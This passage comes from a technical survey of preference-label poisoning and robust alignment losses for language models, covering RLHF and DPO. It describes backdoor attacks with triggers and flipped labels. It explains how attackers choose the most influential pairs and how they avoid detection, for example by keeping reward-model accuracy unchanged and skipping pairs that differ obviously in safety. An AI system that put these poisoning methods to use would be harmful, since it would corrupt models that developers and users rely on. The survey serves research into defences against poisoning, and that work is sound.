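An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can need far fewer flips than one who flips at random. In the DPO experiment with a trigger, after five passes through the data, 0.5% selected flips and 4% random flips produced almost the same harmfulness rating, 3.42 and 3.43. The selected pairs were those that a model trained on honest data ranked with the widest gaps. The log-linear theory offers a possible explanation. In that theory the gap is $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot\Delta\psi$, so it is widest when the feature difference is large and points along the direction that honest training has learned. Flipping such a pair pushes the model directly against that direction.

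But after two passes through the data, flipping the selected 0.5% of labels had raised the rating only to 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random flips, and ratings above 4 required 4% of the data. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is much easier to poison than PPO, which had needed about 5% in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. But Rando and Tramèr mostly used random flips and one pass of PPO. At 4% to 5%, random flips had a moderate effect on DPO too, so much of the apparent difference comes from selection and longer training. The DPO experiments confirm that a lower $\beta$ makes a model easier to poison, as in the product example.

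Choosing which examples to poison helped less in RLHF. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning only the conversations with the widest gap between the harmless and the harmful response. This damaged the reward model slightly less than random selection at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and more at 3%. In RankPoison, selected label flips lengthened answers on 73% of prompts and random flips on 57%. But the random flips came only from pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter response, so every flip favoured length. Random flips from the whole dataset would probably have had less effect.

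To hide the attack, RankPoison also avoided pairs with a large difference in safety. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for the random flips. Without this restriction, the attack lengthened answers on 82% of prompts, but 16.7% of answers were harmful, which a developer would be more likely to notice.

### A reward model is easier to poison than a policy

Rando and Tramèr needed 212 poisoned conversations, 0.5% of the dataset, to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, their 7B reward model preferred the harmless response in 43% of test pairs, down from 73%. The policy trained on such a reward model stayed safe until about 5% of the dataset was poisoned. Two passes of PPO, or an attack limited to a single harmful topic, lowered this threshold to 3%.

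The attacker in this setting controls labels but not what the policy generates during reinforcement learning. A reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the policy produces one, and a policy that starts out safe rarely does. More poisoned prompts create more chances for a harmful answer to be produced and reinforced. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to tolerate frequent disagreement between annotators.

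*Best-of-Venom* gives a rough idea of how often the policy must already produce the target behaviour before reinforcement learning for an attack to work. Every attack succeeded when the model produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its samples at that point. Baumgärtner and colleagues had raised this rate by also putting the planted replies into the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage. When they had an unpoisoned reward model rank the poisoned model's answers, it picked few answers with the planted mention until most of the answers contained one. They therefore recommend taking the fine-tuning data and the reward-model data from different sources, so that one poisoned dataset can't affect both.

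DPO has no such sampling stage, which may partly explain why small attacks on it work. Even so, a planted preference doesn't always show up in what the model writes. In the 2026 experiment, DPO taught both models to give the planted responses a higher probability than the rejected ones, but this carried over only partly to new prompts. DPO trains the ratio between the probabilities of two given responses, so one can become more probable than the other and still be too improbable for the model to write.

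### What access an attacker would need

Five per cent of the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used is about 2,100 comparisons. If annotators share the work equally, a twentieth of them supply that many, and a two-hundredth supply 0.5% of the dataset. In a dataset of a million pairs, 0.5% would be 5,000 labels.

However, the smallest attacks require more than labels. To pick the most influential pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues used the whole dataset and a version of the target model trained on honest data, neither of which an annotator normally has. Substituting a public model may not work, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of their top pairs with each other. Wang, Wu and colleagues list their attack's need for an honest reward model as a limitation. The attacks in the log-linear theory require the exact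 features that the policy uses.

Planting an artificial trigger requires control over prompts, which annotators had in Anthropic's dataset because the same person wrote a prompt and judged the responses to it. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the responses. This would not stop an attack that uses an ordinary word as its trigger. One variant of RankPoison used questions beginning with "How" as the trigger and changed only labels. Answers became longer on 70% of prompts with the trigger and on 54% of the others, so the attack also affected prompts without the trigger.

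An attacker who publishes a dataset doesn't have to infiltrate an annotation team. Baumgärtner and colleagues assume only that the attacker can add comparisons to data that a developer later downloads. The planted replies were very similar to honest ones, and the poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones on honest test pairs, at about 72%, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers an attacker with more access, a training platform that finds comparisons on a chosen topic in a customer's dataset and reverses their labels before training the reward model. A language model that helps produce its own preference data could also have much of this access.

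Feedback from ordinary users is the least studied route. Rando and Tramèr warn that quality control becomes harder if developers automatically train on ratings from millions of untrusted chat users. An attacker among them could include a trigger in their own prompts and would see responses from the current model, but wouldn't control which ratings the developer keeps and might contribute only a tiny share of the final dataset. None of these experiments tested an attack through a live feedback system. The closest is the SHP experiment, which used labels from Reddit votes, but Baumgärtner and colleagues added their comparisons to the finished dataset and did not try to influence the votes.

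## Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

A developer who can't clean a dataset before training can instead change the loss to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Each such change depends on an assumption about the errors: that they fall at random, that they are rare, that they stay within some distance of the truth, or that an adversary has placed at most $K$ of them. A loss that corrects for one kind of error can worsen the effect of another.

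### Random flips at a known rate

Suppose chance flips each label with probability $\eta$. Let $d$ be the implicit score of the response labelled the winner minus that of the other response, so that the ordinary DPO loss is $\ell(d)=-\log\sigma(d)$. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, gives each label a weight of $1-\eta$ and its opposite a weight of $\eta$:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=(1-\eta)\,\ell(d)+\eta\,\ell(-d)=\ell(d)+\eta d.$$

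The conservative loss uses label smoothing, a common way to stop classifiers becoming overconfident. On a pair with a single label, ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap. The conservative loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$, which is 2.20 for a flip rate $\eta$ of 10% and 1.39 for 20%.

Smoothing doesn't undo the flips, though. In the earlier example, randomly flipping 20% of the labels turns a true win rate of 90% into 74% and shrinks the score gap from 2.20 to 1.05. Conservative DPO then smooths these already flipped labels, so it fits a win rate of 64% and a gap of 0.59, which are further from the truth than ordinary DPO's estimates.

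Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite label instead of adding it, and rescale:

$$L_{\text{rob}}=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(d)-\eta\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\eta}=\ell(d)-\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\,d.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true label. Take a comparison that A really won, with a score gap of 1 and a flip rate of 20%:

| Loss | Label for A (80%) | Label for B (20%) | Average |
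|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| Robust DPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

The robust average of 0.313 is what ordinary DPO would give with a clean label. Robust DPO adds $\eta/(1-2\eta)$, or 0.333, to the ordinary slopes of 0.269 for a label favouring A and 0.731 for a label favouring B. The average push towards A is then $0.8\times0.602-0.2\times1.064=0.269$, the same as ordinary DPO's with clean labels. With the noisy labels, ordinary DPO's average push is only 0.069. Robust DPO makes every label push harder, including the false ones, which it neither identifies nor discounts. It relies on the correct labels to outweigh them.

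For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d_\phi}{m}},$$

where $d_\phi$ is the number of features and $m$ the number of comparisons. Matching the accuracy of clean labels therefore takes about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many comparisons, the same factor as in the earlier calculation for random flips. Robust DPO removes the bias from the flips but can't restore the information they destroyed. For neural networks, the bound also contains a term that doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

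In the main experiment, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored the results between 0 and 1. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, then flipped each label with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Label smoothing did help in reward models trained for PPO, where the conservative loss scored 0.87, compared with 0.78 for ordinary training and 0.94 for the robust loss. These conditions were ideal for the robust loss, since the flips were independent and the researchers knew their rate.

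They also trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH data without adding any label flips. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO, with GPT-4 as judge.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset. If the true rate is $\eta$ and the developer assumes $a$, the win rate $\hat p$ that robust DPO fits with unlimited labels satisfies

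$$\hat p-\tfrac12=\frac{1-2\eta}{1-2a}\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

For the pair with a true win rate of 90% and a true flip rate of 20%, this gives:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted win rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 26% or more | – | Grows without limit |

It is safer to guess the share of wrong labels too low than too high. Guessing too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while guessing too high exaggerates the gap. If the guess is 26% or more, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training has no finite solution. Any overestimate has this effect on pairs where annotators would always agree.

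When each pair has only one label, robust DPO can widen the gap between the two responses without limit, even when $\eta$ is set to the true rate of wrong labels, because the slope of its loss never drops below $\eta/(1-2\eta)$ in magnitude. Only parameters shared across comparisons, an explicit limit on parameter size, or stopping training early can keep the gap finite. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a limit on parameter size in their theorem. They suggest choosing $\eta$ by cross-validation, and of the four values they tried on HH, from 10% to 40%, the lowest worked best. A developer could also estimate the rate directly by mixing in pairs with an obvious right answer and counting the labeling mistakes.

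An older loss, from Christiano and colleagues, avoids the runaway. It builds random answers into the probability of a label, which amounts to using $-\log[(1-\eta)\sigma(d)+\eta\,\sigma(-d)]$. With unlimited labels and the correct $\eta$, its minimum is at the true gap, although Chowdhury and colleagues object that its average differs from the clean loss. The loss on any one label is at most $-\log\eta$, or 1.61 when $\eta$ is 20%. However, it isn't convex, so training can stop at a poor solution even when the scores are linear, a case in which robust DPO's loss is convex.

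### A separate correction for each label

If wrong labels are rare but not random, a single flip rate describes them badly. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every comparison its own correction $\delta$, which stands for whatever pushed the annotator towards the recorded answer. The label then has probability $\sigma(d+\delta)$, and training minimises

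$$-\log\sigma(d+\delta)+\lambda|\delta|.$$

The penalty $\lambda|\delta|$ keeps most corrections at exactly zero. For a given reward model, the best correction has a simple formula, so the method, called R³M, costs almost nothing extra to run:

$$\delta=\max\Big\{\log\Big(\frac1\lambda-1\Big)-d,\;0\Big\}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ this becomes $\max\{-d,0\}$, so only labels that contradict the reward model receive a correction. Suppose an annotator picks the response that scores 4 lower. Then $d=-4$ and $\delta=4$, and the loss falls from 4.018 to 2.693. More importantly, the slope falls from 0.982 to 0.5. In general, the slope for any label is at most $\lambda$, so a false label keeps some influence, but that influence stops growing with the size of the disagreement once the slope reaches $\lambda$.

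Under the Bradley-Terry model, the weaker response sometimes wins an honest comparison, and R³M can't distinguish these wins from false labels. If two responses have a true reward gap of 1 and all their labels are honest, R³M with $\lambda=0.5$ and unlimited data fits a gap of 1.49 because it discounts the weaker response's wins. Smaller values of $\lambda$ exaggerate the gap more.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a fixed list of responses with a separate score for each. The squared error is at most of the order of

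$$\frac{s+\text{number of scores}}{m},$$

where $s$ is the number of comparisons with a nonzero true correction. The error goes to zero if $s$ grows more slowly than the dataset. If 5% of all labels are false however many the developer collects, $s/m$ stays at 0.05.

However, the theorem doesn't show that the corrections help. Its objective averages the logistic loss over the comparisons but sums the penalties, with $\lambda=1/m$. On the scale of a single comparison's loss, the penalty is therefore 1 per unit of $\delta$. A unit of $\delta$ never lowers that loss by as much as 1, so the best correction is always zero, and the estimate in the theorem is ordinary maximum likelihood.

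The case for the corrections therefore depends on experiments. R³M did better than standard training on three simulated robot tasks under three kinds of labelling error. When combined with DPO to train Llama 2 7B, it also beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation, as judged by Claude 3. Bukharin and colleagues infer that the dialogue and summarisation datasets very likely contain a small percentage of corrupted labels. The improvement could also come from limiting the influence of genuine preferences for the response that most people would rank lower. This would help a model that overfits individual labels, even if none were wrong.

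### Training for the worst nearby data

Distributionally robust methods minimise the loss under the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data, without modelling individual label errors. Their protection depends on which changes the distance allows. Many versions let the mix of comparisons vary, so the worst case gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss. This is useful if users will later ask more questions of a kind that is rare in the dataset, but risky if the loss is high because the labels are false.

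*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which minimises $-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(-\ell/\beta')]$. This weights each comparison by $\exp(-\ell/\beta')$ and so favours comparisons with a low loss. At $\beta'=1$ the weight is proportional to $\sigma(d)$, the probability that the policy gives to the label. A label that contradicts a gap of 4 therefore gets about 1/55 of the weight of one that agrees with it. This works if the policy has learned mostly from honest labels. If false labels have already shaped the policy, the honest labels have the higher loss and get less weight.

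Other versions keep the pairs fixed and let their labels vary. *TPO* (2026) combines uncertainty about labels, prompts and the mix of user groups. To handle uncertain labels, it penalizes gaps that agree with the label, which stops those gaps from growing without limit.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole rankings. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices from the top down. At each step, one of the remaining responses is chosen with probability proportional to its weight. With the earlier weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C, D has probability $\frac{6}{12}\times\frac{3}{6}\times\frac{2}{3}=\frac16$ and a loss of 1.79.

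Wu and colleagues then let an adversary replace the observed ranking with probability $\rho$. The robust loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,L(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}L.$$

Sorting the responses from lowest current score to highest always gives the worst ranking, so a program doesn't have to try all 24 possible rankings of four responses, or all 362,880 of nine. Here the worst ranking is D, C, B, A, with a loss of 5.29, so the robust loss is 2.14 when $\rho=0.1$.

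For two responses, the robust loss reduces to $\ell(d)+\rho\max(d,0)$. This equals conservative DPO when the policy agrees with the label, and ordinary DPO when it doesn't. A false label that contradicts the policy therefore affects training as much as it would under ordinary DPO. The loss does limit overconfidence, including in false labels that the policy has memorised. Wu and colleagues prove that training a log-linear policy finds the minimum of this robust loss, but the policy at that minimum need not rank responses as clean labels would.

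They tested the method on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. They corrupted the training rankings either by swapping the two closest neighbours or by moving a worse response to the top. The results below are for Qwen3-8B. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, measured on clean test rankings.

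| Corrupted training rankings | DPO | Listwise | Robust listwise, $\rho=0.05$ | Robust listwise, $\rho=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40%, close neighbours swapped | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 100%, close neighbours swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40%, worse response on top | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 100%, worse response on top | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

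With $\rho=0.05$, the robust loss improved on the plain listwise loss under every kind of corruption, but by less than 0.01 except when every ranking had the wrong response on top. With $\rho=0.10$, it did worse than the plain loss in all five rows. The robust loss therefore helps only if $\rho$ is chosen well, and Wu and colleagues list the need to tune $\rho$ as a limitation. Most of the advantage over DPO came from using whole rankings.

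In a second experiment, a reward model ranked four new responses from the policy during training. GPT-4 favored the trained model's answers over the dataset's preferred ones 28.9% of the time with $\rho=0.05$ and 23.8% of the time without the robust term, compared with 24.6% for the starting model.

### Removing the pairs an attacker would want

R³M allows for annotators who mislabel on purpose, but it discounts a label only when the label fits the reward model poorly. An alternative is to discount the pairs where a flip could do the most harm, whatever their labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, take this approach, using their earlier result that a flip shifts the gradient of a log-linear policy by a fixed vector. The length of that vector for pair $i$ is

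$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert\psi(x,A)-\psi(x,B)\rVert.$$

Swapping the winner and loser leaves this length unchanged, so a developer can calculate it correctly even when labels are corrupted. Trim-K assumes that the adversary flipped at most $K$ labels. Without identifying which labels are false, it removes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$ and trains on the rest.

Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but reduces the weights of the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$, giving the pair with the $j$-th largest a weight of $\exp(-(K+1-j)/\tau)$. The main experiment uses $K=48{,}000$ and $\tau=20{,}000$, so the pair with the largest $s_i$ has a weight of 0.09, the pair in the middle of the top $K$ has 0.30, and pairs near the cut-off have almost full weight.

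Both methods do some harm of their own, because most of the pairs they remove or discount may have honest labels. The main theorem separates this harm from that of the flips that survive. Let $F$ be the average DPO loss on the $N$ clean comparisons, let $\tilde F$ be the loss that Trim-K minimises on the attacked data, and number the lengths so that $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$. Then, for any set of up to $K$ flips,

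$$\lVert\nabla\tilde F-\nabla F\rVert\;\le\;\underbrace{\frac{K s_{K+1}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j}{N}}_{\text{harm from trimming}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}}_{\text{harm from surviving flips}}.$$

The harm from flipped labels that survive trimming depends on $s_{K+1}$ because no remaining pair has a larger $s_i$. Suppose there are 20,000 comparisons and $K$ is 200. If the 200 largest lengths $s_i$ average 0.15 and the next largest is 0.10, the surviving flips contribute at most 0.0010 and trimming contributes at most 0.0025.

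Without any defence, 200 flips could shift the gradient by at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_j/N$, which is 0.0015 here. The trimming term includes that sum, so this form of the bound is always at least as large as the bound for ordinary DPO and can't show that trimming helps. Yang and colleagues also give a tighter form that replaces the upper limit on the harm from trimming with the actual harm. The actual harm can be much smaller if the removed pairs move the policy in roughly the same direction as the rest, but a defender would need the clean labels to calculate it.

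The gradient bound gives a guarantee for the policy only if the policy is log-linear, training stays within a fixed distance of the reference model, and the remaining pairs vary in every direction that training changes. The distance between the attacked and clean parameters is then at most the gradient bound divided by the curvature $\mu$ of the loss. With 384 features and $\beta=1$, the curvature is at most 1/384 if the pairs vary along every feature, so the parameter bound is at least 384 times as large as the gradient bound.

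Yang and colleagues therefore also test versions with a quadratic penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$. The penalty raises the curvature to $\mu+\lambda$, but it also pulls the policy's parameters toward $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, even when every label is correct.

### Where trimming helps and where it costs

The main test used 160,000 pairs from SHP and a linear policy on fixed embeddings from a small language model. The attacks flipped 30% of the labels, and each defence was given that rate. The numbers below are KL divergences from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean labels, so 0 is a perfect result. WDPO and KLDPO are distributionally robust methods designed for changes in the data.

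| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips on the pairs with the largest $s_i$ | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
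| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Robust DPO was by far the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, although it was given the correct flip rate in both cases. At a flip rate of 30%, it adds 0.75 to the gradient weight of every label. Random flips push the model in many directions and the correct labels outweigh them, but targeted flips reinforce one another.

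Trim-K did best when the adversary flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. The targeted attack instead chose flips that together pushed the policy in the opposite direction from honest training, and Trim-K removed only 42% of those flips. Trim-K lowered the share of false labels from 30% to 25%, but it also discarded 27,768 honest comparisons, and the policy ended up further from the clean policy than with no defence.

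WDPO and KLDPO gave almost the same result in every column, including the one with no attack. They resisted the targeted attack slightly better than Trim-K with a penalty, but they deviated by a similar amount when all the labels were correct.

Trimming as a precaution also changes the trained policy when no attack has happened. On clean SHP data, removing 30% of pairs gave a divergence of 0.018 from the clean-label policy, while Soft-Trim-K gave 0.007. These figures don't show whether answers became worse.

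The researchers repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. This time they measured divergence between only two responses per prompt, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset and share flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP, 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
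| HH-RLHF, 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

At 30%, the penalty provided nearly all the protection, and trimming added little. At 5%, which is closer to the attacks that have worked on language models, the penalty made the deviation about twice as large or worse. Trim-K alone did no better than ordinary DPO in any row.

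Choosing $K$ is also a problem. In another test with 20% of labels flipped, the researchers chose $K$ by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a real defender wouldn't have. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice in eight of nine runs was to remove nothing.

None of this involved training a language model. In the largest SHP test, 35,256 pairs had responses with identical features, so their labels had no effect. The researchers also tried a small neural network on top of the embeddings, where the lengths $s_i$ change during training. The theorem doesn't cover this case. Under a 30% targeted attack, the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.213 to 0.141, adding trimming reduced it to 0.115, and recalculating the lengths every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106.

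### What corruption costs the final policy

The guarantees for R³M and Trim-K concern scores, gradients and parameters. Mandal and colleagues (2024) instead worked out how far a single trained policy falls short of the best one when an adversary can alter a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, including the responses themselves. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) summarises those results and extends them to several agents with different preferences.

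For linear rewards and data that cover every direction, their method estimates the rewards with a version of maximum likelihood that resists outliers. It then plans pessimistically, as Zhu and colleagues do for clean data. Leaving out the number of agents, features and steps, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\xi}+\frac{1}{\xi\sqrt m}.$$

The coverage $\xi$ is the average squared difference between compared responses along the feature direction where they differ least. Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the part of the error that depends on $m$, so an error of about $\varepsilon/\xi$ (with the exponent on $\varepsilon$ very slightly below 1) remains even with unlimited data.

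Comparing a single pair of responses, A and B, shows why some error has to remain. Suppose annotators prefer A 52% of the time, and an adversary flips 5% of all labels so that A appears to win 47% of the time. Someone who sees the 47% and knows that up to 5% of labels may be false can conclude only that the true figure is between 42% and 52%. Collecting more labels would not narrow this range if the same share were corrupted in the same way.

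Coverage matters because the adversary can concentrate on the kinds of comparison that are rare in the data. In the earlier example, 50 of 20,000 comparisons involved a product recommendation. An adversary with a budget of 0.25% could rewrite all of them, and no training method could then learn what the annotators thought. Large embeddings make high coverage impossible. If features have length at most 1, the squared differences sum to at most 4 across all directions, so with 4,000 features $\xi$ can't exceed 0.001. The ratio $\varepsilon/\xi$ is then at least 1 once the adversary controls 0.1% of the data.

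Developers also do not need full coverage, which includes directions that matter only for bad policies. If the data cover only a good policy, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Nika and colleagues report that, for a single policy, Mandal's group obtained $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ with a simple optimisation method and $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with a more elaborate one. At 1% corruption and ignoring constants, the guarantees are 0.01 for full coverage, 0.1 for $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and 0.32 for $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

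With several agents, the data must also cover what happens when any one of them departs from the joint plan. Nika and colleagues again reach a $\sqrt\varepsilon$ bound, but finding the plan is computationally impractical unless they accept a weaker kind of equilibrium.

Assuming that only a few features matter can reduce the dependence on their number. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) replace the total number of features in such bounds with the number that affect the outcome. But their data contain numerical rewards, and nobody has shown that this approach works for comparisons.

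When a system collects labels as it learns, researchers measure regret, the total shortfall over all rounds. Shi and colleagues showed that biased sources cause a loss of at least $\omega$, however many sources there are, and they give an algorithm that nearly achieves this bound. The algorithm weights comparisons to limit the influence of bias, and its regret is about $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$ for $T$ rounds and $M$ sources. They also construct a case in which simply pooling the labels gives regret of $\omega\sqrt T$. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and a bias budget of $\omega=50$, regret is about 100 with the algorithm and 5,000 with pooling, ignoring constants and logarithms.

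Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider a developer who cares about the worst outcomes, measured by the average result in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. An adversary may flip up to $C$ labels over $T$ rounds. Their algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when it tests something the earlier data barely covered, and fixes the weight before the label arrives. If it knows how the environment behaves, its regret is at most of the order of

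$$\frac{d_\phi}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\alpha}}+\frac{d_\phi\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns score gaps into probabilities. Focusing on the worst 5% of cases instead of the average multiplies the ordinary cost of learning by 4.5 but the cost of corruption by 20, because flips can concentrate on the rare cases that count. If $C$ is fixed, the regret per round goes to zero. If the adversary flips a constant share of labels, a constant regret per round remains in the bound.

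| Method | Error model | What the developer must know or set | Guarantee | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | Random flips | Flip rate | Limits the gap on a pair with one label, but doesn't recover the true scores | Llama 2 7B |
| Robust DPO | Independent flips at one rate below 50% | Flip rate | For log-linear policies, error shrinks as $\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)\sqrt m}$ | Llama 2 7B |
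| R³M | A few false labels, placed anywhere | Penalty $\lambda$ | Error vanishes if the share of false labels does, but the proof doesn't rely on the corrections | Llama 2 7B |
| Robust listwise training | Each ranking changes with probability up to $\rho$ | $\rho$ | Training a log-linear policy minimises the robust loss, which may not give the true ranking | Qwen3-8B |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Up to $K$ chosen flips | Upper limit on $K$ | Limits the distance from the clean-label policy if the policy is log-linear | Small neural network on fixed embeddings |
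| Outlier-resistant likelihood with pessimism | Adversary alters a share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons | $\varepsilon$ and the coverage of the data | Shortfall of order $\varepsilon$ with full coverage and $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with partial coverage, however much data | No language model |
| Ni and Lai's weighting | Up to $C$ chosen flips during learning | Upper limit on $C$ | Regret from corruption grows as $C/\alpha$ | No language model |

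## What correct comparisons still leave out

At best, the methods in that table recover the policy that clean labels would have produced, and clean labels can still produce a bad policy. Even if every annotator answers sincerely, nobody clicks the wrong button and no adversary alters the data, each label records only which response an annotator preferred. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect feedback effectively and without bias when preferences are highly subjective.

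### Votes do not measure what is at stake

Suppose 60% of users gain 0.5 if the model gives response A instead of response B, and the other 40% lose 4. If annotators pick whichever response is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons. But the average effect of choosing A is $0.6\times0.5-0.4\times4=-1.3$. As in the earlier product example, a policy trained on this 60/40 split with $\beta=0.1$ would favour A by about 58 to 1, and collecting more labels would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

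This counts as a failure only if one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss and the developer wants a high average across users. A developer who only wants to satisfy most users would not consider it a failure.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the user's income "hidden context" because it affects the reward model's training labels but is not included in its input.

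They prove that the fitted scores still match the Borda ranking, whatever the hidden context, when annotators compare every pair equally often. They also show what the Borda count does with people who disagree:

$$\text{Borda}(a)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}\big[F(u(a))\big].$$

Here $u(a)$ is how much a person values response $a$, and $F$ converts that value into a percentile among the values that person gives all the responses. Someone who slightly prefers a response and someone whose education depends on it can therefore contribute the same percentile.

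The reward model can also rank responses wrongly when the majority in every pair prefers the response with the higher average value. Suppose 60% of people value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the rest value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, and the majority prefers A to B, A to C, and B to C. But A has a Borda score of 0.6 and B has 0.7, because everyone prefers B to C, so the reward model ranks B first. If the developer had left C out of the dataset, the model would have ranked A first.

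Preference learning recovers the order of the averages when people's departures from the average opinion are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without some such condition, no method can recover the order in every case, even from unlimited comparisons.

Real annotators, however, choose less consistently when their preferences are weak, so their choices carry some information about strength. If everyone in the 60/40 example follows their own Bradley-Terry model, those who gain 0.5 choose A 62% of the time and those who lose 4 choose it 2% of the time. A then wins only 38% of comparisons, so the reward model correctly ranks B above A. But this information fades as preferences become stronger. If every gain and loss is multiplied by four, A wins 53% of comparisons even though the average effect of choosing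 it is −5.2. The people who lose were already choosing B almost every time, so their labels barely change when their losses grow.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the trained policy, in the worst case over possible populations. In their model each person follows a separate Bradley-Terry model, with scores that range from 0 to at most $s$. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

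$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $s=5$.

The proof uses a population whose preferences split evenly between every pair of responses. Take $s=5$, and suppose about 20% of people score one special response at 5 and everything else at 0. The other 80% score the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.5. The special response then wins exactly half its comparisons, like all the others, so nothing in the data distinguishes it. Its average score is about 1.0, compared with 0.4 for the rest. If people supply several comparisons each, a method could in principle find the minority from patterns in their answers. The bound still applies to RLHF and other methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other one.

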